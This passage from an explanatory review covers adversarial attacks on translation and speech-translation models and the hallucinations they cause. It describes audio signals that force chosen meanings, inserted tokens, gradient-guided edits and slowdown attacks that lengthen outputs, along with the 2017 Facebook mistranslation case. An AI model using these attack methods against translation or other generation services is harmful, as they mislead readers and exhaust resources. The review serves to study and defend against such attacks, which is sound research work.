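Seamless Medium, the smaller model, was easier to attack than Seamless Large at all three signal levels, although the gap was substantial only with the quietest signal. Larger size may help a little, but the evidence comes from two models and a dozen recordings, and Seamless Large still failed in more than half of the quietest attacks.

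The added signal was probably audible, although Liu and colleagues call it imperceptible. The recordings scored about 1.4 at ε = 0.1 and only about 2.4 at ε = 0.01 on PESQ, a standard estimate of speech quality that runs from roughly 1 to 4.5. Ratings from 20 listeners suggest that most of the speech was still easy to understand at ε = 0.1.

The attack also worked in languages it was not optimised for. When Liu and colleagues optimised the signal for English, Mandarin, German and French, the same recording produced the target meaning in 53 of 60 cases in Italian and 55 of 60 in Spanish. This would help an attacker at an international event, where one speech is translated into many languages.

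They also adjusted a music generator until Seamless or Canary translated its music as the target sentence. Music without words has nothing to translate, so any sentence is an error. The attack worked about half the time when they played the music through a loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone or phone.

Defending against these attacks is harder than removing invisible characters, because a recording has no standard form to restore. Storing the sound with only 8 bits per sample reduced successful attacks on Seamless Large from 52 to 12 out of 60. However, the output still did not convey what the speaker said, as its similarity to the original meaning rose only from 0.03 to 0.14, on a scale where 1 means the same.

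## Why can one added word produce a translation unrelated to its source?

The attacks on pretrained systems used gradients or repeated queries to find harmful edits, but a simpler method also works against some models. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) inserted single tokens into source sentences without calculating which would do harm. The resulting translations were often unrelated to the source, and the researchers called these outputs hallucinations. Later papers usually cite this work under the name of co-author Katherine Lee.

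### Inserting a single token

*Hallucination*, an online summary of the experiment, describes a small recurrent German-to-English model with attention. The researchers chose the 100 most common tokens, the 100 rarest, 100 from in between, and punctuation marks. They inserted one token at a time into a sentence, at the beginning, at the end, just before the end, or at a random place in the middle.

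Adding one word could make a recurrent model hallucinate on 73% of the test sentences with greedy decoding and on 48% with beam search. A tiny Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time, even though it translated clean text slightly worse than the recurrent models.

The 73% and 48% figures seem to count a sentence if any insertion produced an unrelated translation, and the researchers had more than 300 tokens to try. The figures therefore measure how many sentences are vulnerable to at least one insertion, and the chance that one stray word ruins a translation is much lower.

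The failures took four forms: fluent sentences about something else, repetitions of the same phrase, output that stayed mostly in German, and output that jumped straight to the end of the sentence.

### A rule for counting failures

Agarwal and colleagues counted failures with two thresholds. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, use almost the same rule. Let r be the reference, y the model's translation of the original source, and y′ its translation after the insertion. The model hallucinates under perturbation if

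A(y, r) > 0.09 and A(y′, y) < 0.01

A is an adjusted BLEU score from 0 to 1 that counts only single words (weight 1) and pairs of words (weight 0.8). Weights in BLEU are exponents, so A = p₁ × p₂^0.8, where p₁ and p₂ are the match rates for single words and pairs. This formula leaves out the penalty for short outputs.

In an invented example, the source is "Gestern haben wir das Haus verkauft", the reference is "we sold the house yesterday", and the model writes "yesterday we sold the house". All five words and three of the four pairs match, so A is 0.75^0.8, or 0.79, and the sentence passes the first test. Then "und" (and) is added at the front of the source. If the output becomes "and yesterday we sold the house", it scores 0.70 against the earlier output, and the translation is still correct. If it becomes "the committee adopted this proposal", only "the" matches and no pairs do, so the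 score is 0 and the output counts as a hallucination under the rule.

The first threshold excludes sentences that the model already translated badly. The second compares the model's two outputs, so it can penalise a good paraphrase, as Niu and colleagues' consistency score can. "Our home changed hands a day earlier" would also score 0 in this example. Such false alarms are more likely in short sentences, where a paraphrase can easily share no words with the original.

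### Do models fail on sentences they have memorised?

Raunak and colleagues proposed that the sentences most at risk are those a model has memorised from its training data. They took the idea from work on image classifiers. A network can learn a general rule for common kinds of examples, but it may have to memorise rare ones individually.

To measure this for a pair of sentences i, they compared models that had trained on the pair with models that had not:

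memorisation of i = average score on i with the pair in training − average score on i without it

Ten Transformers were each trained on a random 101,000 of about 160,000 German–English pairs from TED talks, so about six models saw a typical pair. A pair's memorisation value was the difference in average score between the models that had trained on it and those that hadn't. The score was the similarity between a model's output and the reference, measured by chrF in the main version. The pair "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" and "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a value of 0.94. Models that had seen it reproduced the English almost exactly, and the others produced almost entirely different text. A sentence about people with the same brain and the same EEG had a value of 0 because training on it made no difference to the score.

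They then compared the 100 most memorised sentences with 100 random ones from the rest of the training data. They added each of 30 common words to the start of every sentence, because this was the most reliable position in Agarwal and colleagues' results.

| Score used to measure memorisation | Memorised sentences that failed | Random sentences that failed | Failed insertions, memorised | Failed insertions, random |
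|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 | 1 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 | 2 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 | 4 | 30 | 5 |

Measured with chrF, about 14% of the 3,000 insertions into memorised sentences caused a failure, compared with one in 3,000 insertions into the random sentences. In a further test using BLEU, failures became more common as the memorisation value rose.

The gap is large, but the way Raunak and colleagues measured memorisation may account for part of it. A high value means that a model not trained on the pair would produce something very different from the reference. If the extra word only stops the model from recognising the sentence, its output should therefore change drastically. The new output could still be correct. "And yum, yum, yum, yum" is a reasonable translation of "und mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam", but the rule would count it as a hallucination.

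Many of the memorised sentences were also strange because they consisted of repetitions or arithmetic, such as a list of the powers of two. An added word may easily disrupt the translation of such sentences whether or not the model has memorised them.

Raunak and colleagues also compared attention in the decoder's last layer:

| Measure | Memorised | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of attention | 1.85 | 2.70 |
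| Entropy of diagonal attention | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Share of attention on the last source token | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Entropy is low when attention is concentrated on a few tokens. Earlier researchers had seen the same concentration in hallucinated translations, so Raunak and colleagues treat it as a further link between the two. Sentence length could also affect the comparison, because attention can spread more widely over a longer sentence, but Raunak and colleagues do not report sentence lengths for the two groups.

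All of these results come from models with 42 million parameters trained on a small dataset. Raunak and colleagues expect the result to hold for larger systems because rare sentences occur in any collection of text, but they did not test this.

### What mismatched training pairs do

Models also hallucinate on unaltered text. Raunak and colleagues divide these hallucinations into two types. A detached output is fluent but completely inadequate as a translation. For example, the translation of one German sentence about checks and controls began "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory output is also inadequate, and it repeats the same sequence of words.

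They suspected that both types come from training pairs in which the "translation" belongs to another sentence. Programs that collect text from the web can easily produce such pairs. To test this, they added 21,000 mismatched pairs to the TED talks, so that about 12% of the training data was mismatched. They varied how often the German and English sides of these pairs repeated, trained a model on each version, and checked its translations of 21 German sentences by hand. The last column shows what each model wrote for a sentence about an unpleasant situation that "we want to avoid in future".

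| Mismatched pairs | BLEU on ordinary test | Result on the 21 sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | No hallucinations | this is an unpleasant situation that we're trying to avoid in the future |
| 21,000 German, 21,000 English | 33.8 | 7 hallucinations | the us, in particular, is not alone. |
| 21,000 German, 21 English | 33.3 | 9 hallucinations, mostly copies of training sentences | the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this. |
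| 21 German, 21,000 English | 34.0 | 16 oscillatory outputs | the us, for example, has been in the past two decades … |
| 21 German, 21 English | 33.9 | Exact copies of the false translations | that is what she said. |

In the last two rows, the repeated German sentences were the 21 test sentences, so those models had been trained on each of them 1,000 times with a false translation. The models in the second and third rows were never trained on the test sentences and still hallucinated on at least a third of them.

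This is stronger evidence than the memorisation result because the researchers changed the training data and observed the effect. The effect also depended on the kind of mismatch. The model mostly produced repetitive text when one German sentence had a thousand unrelated translations, and it copied the shared translations when thousands of German sentences had the same few. The pattern was similar but weaker from English into German, with ten oscillatory outputs and two or three hallucinations in the second and third rows.

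Average BLEU on the ordinary test hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the problem. The experiment did not involve inserted words, so it shows where unrelated text can come from, but not why "und" might trigger it.

Much larger models also reproduce bad training data. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied Meta's M2M-100, which was trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs. More than one in eight of the hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. Different versions of the model produced the same toxic sentences for unrelated sources, and the researchers found exact copies of these sentences in the web text used to build the training data.

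Hallucinations can also multiply when developers train a new model on an older model's translations, a method called distillation. Raunak and colleagues automatically counted 41 suspect translations in the TED data. The count rose to 120 when a model trained without added noise translated the same sentences, and to 688 when the model had trained on thousands of sources sharing 21 translations. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that giving the new model several alternative translations of each sentence reduced hallucinations in most language pairs. English to Bambara was an exception because the older model was especially poor.

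### Is the decoder still using the source?

A decoder may produce a translation unrelated to its source because it stops using the source and continues the text it has already written. Attention weights are a poor test of this. In *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found that a decoder can give a large weight to the symbol marking the end of the source while taking almost no information from it. High attention on that symbol tends to mean that the decoder is relying on its own earlier words.

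Their alternative, ALTI+, uses the fact that each vector in a Transformer's attention layer is a sum of contributions from the vectors below it. A contribution counts for more the closer it is to the sum. For example, the sum (3, 1) might be made up of (2, 1) from one token and (1, 0) from another. Size and distance are both measured by adding absolute values, so the sum has size 4, and the contributions are at distances 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting these distances from 4 leaves 3 and 1, so the tokens' shares are 75% and 25%.

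ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each path through the network from an input token to the output, and adds the products for all of that token's paths. This gives each output word one share for every source token and one for every earlier output word.

Ferrando and colleagues found that the source's share fell sharply during hallucinations. But they caused these hallucinations by inserting an unknown token into the translation, not the source. A decoder may well behave differently when its own text is damaged than when the source is.

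Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, took 50,000 English–Chinese training pairs and altered the source sentences by either deleting letters, capitalising words or adding a token at the start. Using thresholds similar to Raunak and colleagues', they collected 623 hallucinations from deleted letters, 270 from capitals and 1,307 from added tokens. In one case, deleting a few letters from a passage about Republicans Abroad led to a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to delete comments. The sentence reads like a website notice, which the model may have picked up from its training data.

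Xu and colleagues measured contributions with layerwise relevance propagation. This method gives the chosen output word a relevance of 1 and passes that relevance back through the network, dividing it at each step among the inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit has a relevance of 0.4 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.3 and 0.1.

The source's total share turned out to be slightly higher in the hallucinations than in the good translations, by about 0.1. The decoder had not stopped using the source, but it was using it in an unusual way:

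- A small number of source tokens accounted for most of the contribution.
- These tokens were mostly near the beginning of the sentence, even when the misspellings were at random positions.
- The pattern barely changed from one output word to the next, whereas in a normal translation the decoder draws on different source words as it goes along.

To check whether the same signs appear without perturbation, Xu and colleagues trained a small classifier on the artificial hallucinations and applied it to human-labelled translations of unaltered text. Given one hallucination and one other translation, the classifier ranked the hallucination as more suspicious 91% of the time for German to English and 97% for English to Chinese. Without the measure of how little the pattern changed, the figures fell to 77% and 80%. Hallucinations from edited and ordinary text therefore show similar signs inside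 the model, at least for these two Transformers.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict, since they used different measures and damaged different texts. A high total share also doesn't mean the output reflects the source's meaning. If the decoder keeps drawing on the same few tokens, it has little information about the rest of the sentence.

### Unfamiliar tokens near the start

Tang, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution*, studied a Romanian-to-English Transformer trained on noisy data. The model often failed on sentences containing a token outside its vocabulary. For example, one source sentence, about a journalist founding a periodical called "Cugetul", contained an opening quotation mark that was not in its vocabulary, and the model translated the sentence as one about Article 6 of an EU directive.

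They tested whether the unknown token was the cause by inserting it at different positions in 200 sentences that the model had translated well. For comparison, they inserted the common Romanian token "e" at the same positions. The unknown token damaged the translations much more, and it did the most damage near the start of the sentence.

The shift in token positions alone cannot explain most of the damage. A Transformer receives the position of each token as well as the token itself, and a token added at the front moves every other token along by one. Adding "e" causes exactly the same shift.

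How the particular model was trained also matters. The lowest BLEU score against a model's own original translations was about 30 for the Romanian model and about 50 for an Estonian-to-English model.

Raunak and colleagues caused hundreds of failures by adding common words, so a token does not have to be rare to cause one. They did not test rare words, and they deliberately chose sentences that the model had memorised. The start of the sentence was a weak point in both experiments and in Xu and colleagues' analysis of source contributions.

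Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, also locate the problem early in the network. They tested how well a simple program could predict the right translation of each word from the model's internal vectors. Using only the initial token vectors, it was right 39% of the time for TED talks as a whole and 29% of the time for hallucinated sentences. The gap had hardly grown after six encoder layers.

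This result is less convincing than it looks because they counted any translation with almost no overlap with the reference as a hallucination. That included 679 of 2,000 film and television subtitles, many of which were probably reasonable translations of short lines that the human translator had worded freely. Freely worded references would also make the right word harder to predict, whatever the state of the model.

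### Which explanation fits best?

Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the decoder was unstable, so that a small disturbance grew with every word. To test this, they replaced the recurrent units with a type that cannot behave chaotically. According to *Hallucination*, the model then hallucinated significantly more often. The model can therefore hallucinate without chaotic behaviour in those units.

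The improvement from beam search shows that the decoder still plays a part. In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) found that hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text are partly due to a mismatch between training and use. During training, the decoder always sees the correct previous words, but in use it sees its own, including any mistakes. A training method that lets the model learn from its own outputs reduced these hallucinations.

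When one version of M2M-100 hallucinated, Guerreiro and colleagues gave the same sentence to another version trained on the same data. Switching models fixed repetitive (oscillatory) outputs more often than detached ones. This suggests that detached outputs depend more on what the models learned from their training data, while repetition more often comes from how a particular model decodes.

There is also evidence that the way a model uses the source can be a cause of these failures, not just a symptom. Tang and colleagues continued training their Romanian model with an added penalty for spreading its reliance thinly over many source tokens. Its BLEU score on the worst-translated sentences rose to 24.5, compared with 10.7 after the same amount of extra training without the penalty. They had no reference translations, so they computed these scores by translating the English back into Romanian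 and comparing the result with the source.

Their penalty is hard to reconcile with the other studies, though. Tang and colleagues found that hallucinations drew on the source too diffusely, while Xu and colleagues found that they relied on too few tokens. The difference may come from the models or from how the studies measured contributions. Either way, no single pattern of source use reliably indicates a hallucination.

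These explanations are compatible. Mismatched training pairs can teach a model to produce unrelated sentences, an unexpected token can disrupt how it processes the source, and the decoder can then continue fluently after a wrong start. The effect of mismatched pairs has the best experimental support. The role of memorisation is the least certain, because nobody has varied how well a model memorised a sentence and then repeated the insertion. Removing the sentence pair from the training data would not be a fair test, because the model would then usually translate the original sentence too differently from the reference.

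### Large language models

Guerreiro and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, in March 2023, on English sentences with misspellings, wrong capitals or common tokens added at the start. Failures were rare in all the models they tested, averaging below 0.3% of sentences in every group of languages, but GPT-3.5 failed in different ways, often by writing in the wrong language, adding extra text or declining to translate. In one case, it replied that the sentence could not be translated into Vietnamese because it was in English. It produced none of the repetitive strings of characters common in the M2M-100 outputs.

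Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers asked for another translation. GPT-3.5 sampled its outputs at random, so chance, rather than the edit, may have caused some of the bad translations.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also broadened. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces the term to translations that became unrelated to their source when the input was perturbed. In summarisation, it came to mean any statement that the original document does not support, even a true one. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) extends it to translations in the wrong language, refusals and irrelevant text. A hallucination rate for a current language model may therefore include many outputs that Raunak and colleagues would not have counted.

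Newer models still produce text with no basis in the source. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) reports that language models sometimes add such text, and that it is harder to detect than repetition because part of the output may still be a correct translation.

In languages with little training data, a model can hallucinate even without an added word. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that hallucinations were common when language models translated Dinka and Kanuri into English. Some outputs were completely random, some were on the same topic as the source sentence but didn't translate it, and others added invented content to a real translation. A few were whole sentences built around one key word from the source. Many of the hallucinations had religious themes, perhaps because much of the translated text available in these languages is religious.

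## How does a generator's failure differ from a classifier's wrong label?

Much of the research on adversarial examples deals with classifiers, programs that give each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "not spam". A classifier's label is either right or wrong. A translation can go wrong in many more ways, and some of them do far more harm than others. Here are some invented translations of a German sentence whose reference is "The patient must not take the medicine":

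| Failure | Output | Output words that match the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse | The patient must not take the medicament | 6 of 7 |
| Wrong in one decisive word | The patient must take the medicine | 6 of 6 |
| Unrelated | Our train leaves at nine | 0 of 5 |
| Wrong language | Le patient ne doit pas prendre le médicament | 1 of 8 |
| Repetitive | The patient the patient the patient | 3 of 6 |
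| Too long | The correct sentence, then hundreds of other words | 7 of several hundred |

The second output is the most dangerous, but every word in it matches.

Translations that look roughly right can also contain several kinds of error. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* sorts the errors its testing program found into five types: missing content, added content, mistranslated words or phrases, modifiers attached to the wrong word, and correctly translated words that together give the wrong meaning. Mistranslated words and wrong overall meaning were the most common.

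### What counts as a successful attack?

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label from right to wrong. The closest equivalent for a generator is any change to the output, but this goal is too easy to achieve. If an edit had a 1% chance of changing each token independently, it would change 18% of twenty-token outputs. Cheng and colleagues left this goal out of their experiments because their attack, Seq2Sick, could easily achieve it every time, and because the changed word might be as unimportant as "the".

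Stricter rules miss serious errors. Dropping the "not" in the example above would not count as a success in Seq2Sick's non-overlap attack, because the first three words stay the same. It would not count as a hallucination under Raunak and colleagues' thresholds either.

Wang and colleagues describe translation as classification with unlimited possible labels, and they measure an attack by the relative fall in BLEU or chrF. This measure doesn't require a threshold, but the average doesn't show how the damage is spread.

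The same difficulty arises when the classifier is a large language model, because it generates its label as text. Given a list of six emotions that includes "Joy", a model may answer "Happy", which is not on the list. Wang and colleagues count an attack on such a model as successful if the answer changes, so a change from "Joy" to "Happy" would count, although the two mean nearly the same.

Serious errors can also be too rare to affect an average. *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion* (2022) describes severe errors in translation between Chinese and English caused by deleting a single character. The researchers used a program to find the badly damaged translations, then sorted them by hand.

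### Decision boundaries and guarantees

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that receive one label from those that receive another. An attacker looks for a small edit that moves an input across the boundary, and inputs far from it are harder to attack.

With greedy decoding, a model produces a twenty-token translation by making twenty classifications in a row, each with the whole vocabulary as its labels. The output changes if any one of them crosses a decision boundary, but many of these crossings are harmless. If the decoder gives "big" a probability of 0.41 and "large" 0.40, a tiny edit to the input may swap them without affecting the meaning. Closeness to a boundary is therefore a poor indicator of how dangerous an edit is.

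Certified robustness is a proof that no edit within agreed limits can change a classifier's label for a given input. The simplest way to prove this is to try every allowed edit, such as all 2,500 one-letter replacements in a 100-letter sentence, and check that the label never changes.

A tester could also translate all 2,500 versions, but would then have to decide which of the new translations are acceptable. Requiring identical output would fail a model for replacing "big" with "large". Requiring a minimum chrF score would guarantee only the score, and a translation that omits a "not" may still pass. So a guarantee for generated text is only as useful as the property it covers. If the system samples its output, the guarantee also has to be about probabilities.

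One advantage of requiring identical output is that a tester can prove it one token at a time. The tester checks that, given the original translation's first t − 1 tokens, no permitted edit changes the most probable token at position t. If this holds at every position, greedy decoding must produce the original translation for every permitted edit. Failure at even one position breaks the proof, because the later tokens then follow a different beginning.

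### How one wrong token affects the next

A classifier makes one prediction, but a decoder has to continue from its own earlier output, and standard training doesn't teach it to recover from mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

Wang and Sennrich took a Transformer that had learned German-to-English translation from medical texts and tested it on sentences from software manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged 33% of the outputs to be hallucinations, meaning at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source, compared with 1% for medical texts. For "Wir haben ihn gefunden" (We found him), the model wrote "Do not pass it." A line from the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

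To see how the model comes to complete such sentences, they compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct translation of each source sentence and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two had similar probabilities, so once an output had started wrongly, the later probabilities did little to favour a return to the source.

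They then continued training with a method called minimum risk training. The model generates several translations ỹ of a source x, and training reduces their expected loss:

risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Δ is the loss of ỹ against the reference y, here 1 minus a sentence-level BLEU score. If two candidates have losses of 0.2 and 0.9 and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the risk is 0.41. Moving the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the risk to 0.27. The candidates come from the model itself, so training now includes the model's own mistakes.

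Minimum risk training reduced hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts from 33% to 26% and widened the gap in probability between correct and random sentences. BLEU rose only from 11.2 to 12.0, and on medical texts it hardly changed. The result supports exposure bias as one cause of hallucinations, but most of them remained. Wang and Sennrich did not test edited sentences, so they did not show how often a typo leads to a hallucination.

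*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes replacing 10% of the tokens in the human translations with random ones, a simpler way to expose the decoder to mistakes during training.

### The same model with a different decoder

A classifier with ten labels can compare them all and choose the most probable, but a translation system can't compare every possible sentence, so its search method also affects which errors appear.

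Suppose the correct translation's first token has a probability of 0.2 and each of its next five tokens has 0.3. The first token of an unrelated sentence has a probability of 0.02, but each of its next five has 0.5. Greedy decoding rejects the unrelated sentence at the first step. A wide beam may keep it, and by the sixth token its total probability is 0.00063, compared with 0.00049 for the correct translation.

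Wang and Sennrich found this pattern on the unfamiliar texts. The table gives the share of hallucinations, with BLEU in brackets:

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| Minimum risk | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

For both models, a beam width of 4 gave the highest BLEU score but more hallucinations than a beam width of 1. A developer who chose the beam width by BLEU would have accepted more translations unrelated to the source. The figures for beam widths of 1 and 50 come from 200 sentences each, so they could be off by about six points.

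Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite when they inserted tokens into sentences. Beam search produced fewer hallucinations than greedy decoding. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of difficult input, so neither shows whether a wider beam generally increases or reduces hallucinations.

Another approach is to give up looking for the most probable output. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, drew up to 100 random translations from a model and chose the one most similar to the rest:

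y* = the sample sᵢ with the highest average of u(sᵢ, sⱼ) over all samples sⱼ

The function u measures similarity, and their main version used chrF. For a small invented example, let u be the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

| Sample | Average similarity to the other three |
|---|---|
| We found him | 0.38 |
| We have found him | 0.45 |
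| We have found it | 0.38 |
| Do not pass it | 0.05 |

The method picks "We have found him". It rejects "Do not pass it", even if the model assigns it the highest probability of the four, because that sentence has almost nothing in common with the others.

In a similar test, again with a model trained on medical texts, this method produced fewer hallucinations than beam search and scored higher in two of the four unfamiliar subject areas. On familiar kinds of text, it came close to beam search but did not beat it.

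The difference was larger when Müller and Sennrich deliberately added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When copies made up about 10% of the data, beam search copied the source around half the time, and the new method did so less than 10% of the time. The same trained model can therefore look badly broken or fairly sound depending on the decoder. They acknowledge that the test was artificial, because developers can easily remove such copies.

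Choosing by agreement works when bad outputs are rare or different from each other. If an edit made most of the samples wrong in the same way, it would lead to choosing one of the wrong ones. The method also requires many translations of every sentence and thousands of comparisons between them. Müller and Sennrich did not test it on typos or attacks.

### Making the output too long

An ordinary classifier does about the same amount of computation for any input of a given length. A generator runs its decoder once for every output token, so an attacker can slow it down by making the output longer. In one example from *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), adding the letter "b" to a German word increased a public translation model's running time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds.

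The attack looks for the edit, within a size limit, that causes the most decoder steps. A count of steps has no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues minimise a related quantity:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ [ pᵢ(end) + pᵢ(oᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ(end) is the probability of the end symbol at position i, and pᵢ(oᵢ) is the probability of the token the model currently produces there. The first term delays the end of the sentence.

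*NICGSlowDown* (2022) describes a similar attack on image-captioning programs and explains the reason for the second. In one of its examples, the end symbol has a probability of 0.91 at the sixth position. Lowering this probability is difficult while the words before it stay the same, because they already form a complete caption. The attack therefore also makes the current words less probable, so that the output changes.

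Chen and colleagues use the gradient of f to find the source token that matters most, and then try three kinds of edit. They show them on the question "Do you know who Rie Miyazawa is?":

- Inserting a character gives "Miya-zawa".
- Replacing a token with any other gives "Do Hello know who …".
- Replacing a word while preserving the grammatical structure gives "Do you remember who …".

They run the model on the candidates and keep the one with the longest output. With one edit per sentence, the average increases in decoder steps over 1,000 sentences were:

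| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Inserted character | Replaced token | Same structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 564% | 2,698% | 142% |
| T5 | 200 | 169% | 307% | 78% |
| AllenAI | 200 | 35% | 25% | 66% |

The effect varies widely between models. The paper's headline range for the increase in running time is 85% to 3,153%, but this leaves out weaker results, such as the 27% increase from inserted characters in the AllenAI model.

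Attacks on translation quality rarely caused this problem. Seq2Sick, Belinkov and Bisk's synthetic noise, and two metamorphic tests each increased the number of steps by less than 20%. A model can therefore translate misspelled text badly without producing a much longer output, and ordinary typos are unlikely to slow a service down much.

In a test on a phone, translating one sentence 300 times with T5 used less than 1% of the battery, while translating an altered version of the sentence as many times used 30%. Longer output alone probably can't explain this more than thirtyfold increase. A full translation of the 29-word sentence would need around 30 tokens or more, so T5's default limit of 300 tokens allows only about ten times as many steps.

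Chen and colleagues argue that the obvious defence, a small output limit, is impractical because translations vary so much in length. In a large collection of United Nations documents, a limit of 42 tokens would have cut off about half of the translations from Chinese into Russian. Chen and colleagues also found that, of 1,400 public translation models whose settings included a limit, 98% allowed 500 to 600 tokens.

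Their figures support a moderate limit, though. The longest of those Russian translations had 180 tokens, so a limit of 200 would have cut off none of them. A limit based on source length could be tighter still. No English translation in the collection was more than three times as long as its French source, which would allow a limit of 60 tokens for a 20-token sentence. Such a limit also provides a simple guarantee that no edit can make the decoder exceed it.

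Chen and colleagues instead propose a small classifier that reads the encoder's output and stops suspicious inputs before decoding begins. It was 87% to 100% accurate and added less than 1% overhead to translation. Its training and test examples came from the same attack, so these results don't show how well it would stop an attacker trying to evade it.

Feng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLMEffiChecker*, extended the attack to nine models, including some that complete text or write code, and added a version that doesn't need gradients. Adding one letter increased a code-writing model's running time from 0.6 to 9.1 seconds. Some of the popular language models they list allow 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, more than the translation models allow, which leaves more room for this kind of attack.

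### Are generators harder to attack than image classifiers?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that sequence-to-sequence models are "intrinsically more robust" than image classifiers, for two reasons. First, text is discrete, so an attacker can't make tiny changes to a word the way they can change every pixel of an image by an invisible amount. Second, a generator has an almost unlimited number of possible outputs, so an attacker will find it hard to force a particular one.

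They rely on earlier work on image classifiers, which they did not attack themselves. In that work, attackers could almost always make a classifier give a wrong label of their choice without visibly changing the image.

It is reasonable to argue that the larger output space makes a translation model harder to attack when the attacker wants one exact sentence. An image classifier may have 1,000 labels, while a translation model has about 10⁹⁰ possible twenty-token translations. Cheng and colleagues did not try to force whole sentences, but their Seq2Sick attack succeeded less often when it had to insert more keywords.

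The large number of possible outputs makes the attack easier for someone who would accept any serious error, because most of those 10⁹⁰ outputs are bad translations of any given source. Wallace and colleagues' attack on Bing, for example, only had to make the system leave out the rest of the text.

The two reasons, discrete input and unlimited output, are also independent. Text classifiers have discrete input too, so it gives text models an advantage over image models but doesn't give generators one over classifiers. Speech translation has the opposite combination, a continuous input and an unlimited output. Liu and colleagues' attack on Seamless Large still produced the meaning of a chosen sentence in most attempts, which suggests that discrete input provides much of a text model's protection against this kind of attack. The comparison is rough because the target sentences were short and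 the added signal was probably audible.

Cheng and colleagues also point out that people can spot a changed word more easily than a changed pixel. This helps only if somebody reads and understands the source text.

### The 2017 arrest

The seriousness of an error also depends on who reads it and what they do next. On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph on Facebook of himself holding a coffee next to a bulldozer at an Israeli settlement. His Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. He was wrongfully arrested, and the case helped to prompt Ebrahimi and colleagues' research.

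Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man on suspicion of incitement over a "good morning" Facebook post, then released him when they realised the mistake (Magid, 2017, *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post*). According to Haaretz, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post. Police would neither confirm nor deny that account (The Express Tribune, 2017, *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian*).

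This was an ordinary translation error, not an attack, because nobody had altered the caption to mislead the system. Gizmodo's *Palestinian Man Arrested After Facebook Auto-Translates 'Good Morning' as 'Attack Them'* quotes a Facebook engineering manager, who apologised and said the company's systems had "made an error".

The cause of the error is uncertain. Ebrahimi and colleagues assumed that it was a one-character confusion. Readers of Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* (2017) suggested that the system may have mistaken the word for a similar one meaning "slaughter" or "hurt", or used a rare meaning of the correctly spelled word, "to attack in the morning". The caption was in colloquial Arabic, which may have been uncommon in the system's training data.

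One reader reported that Google Translate turned the same word into "Become them". This is also a completely wrong translation of "good morning", and an automatic score might not separate the two errors. But "Become them" is meaningless as a caption, so an officer would probably have doubted the translation. "Attack them" is a normal phrase, and the bulldozer made it seem plausible because attackers had used such vehicles before.

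Readers who don't know the source language can judge a translation only by whether it makes sense in context. They may notice repeated phrases, copied words or the wrong language, but not a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning. A less fluent translation can therefore be safer. After minimum risk training, Wang and Sennrich's model translated the line from the Koran as "Do not apply to dleugner" instead of "Do not drive or use machines". Wang and Sennrich prefer the broken version to a complete hallucination because it is at least an attempt to translate the source. Readers can also tell from the odd word "dleugner" that something went wrong.

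A second translation from the same service is not necessarily a good check. An officer who compared Facebook's Hebrew translation with its English one would have found "attack them" and "hurt them", which seem to confirm each other.

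## What did noise training, adversarial training and spelling correction achieve?

Readers who don't know the source language can't catch a fluent mistranslation, so developers have to prevent it. They can train the model on noisy text, change how it represents words, or correct the text before translation. Belinkov and Bisk tried the first two on the TED talks they had used to demonstrate the problem.

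### Averaging the letters

The simplest defence in "Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" is meanChar, a model that represents each word by the average of its letters' vectors. The words "noise" and "nosie" contain the same letters, so they have the same average, and scrambling the letters within a word cannot affect the translation.

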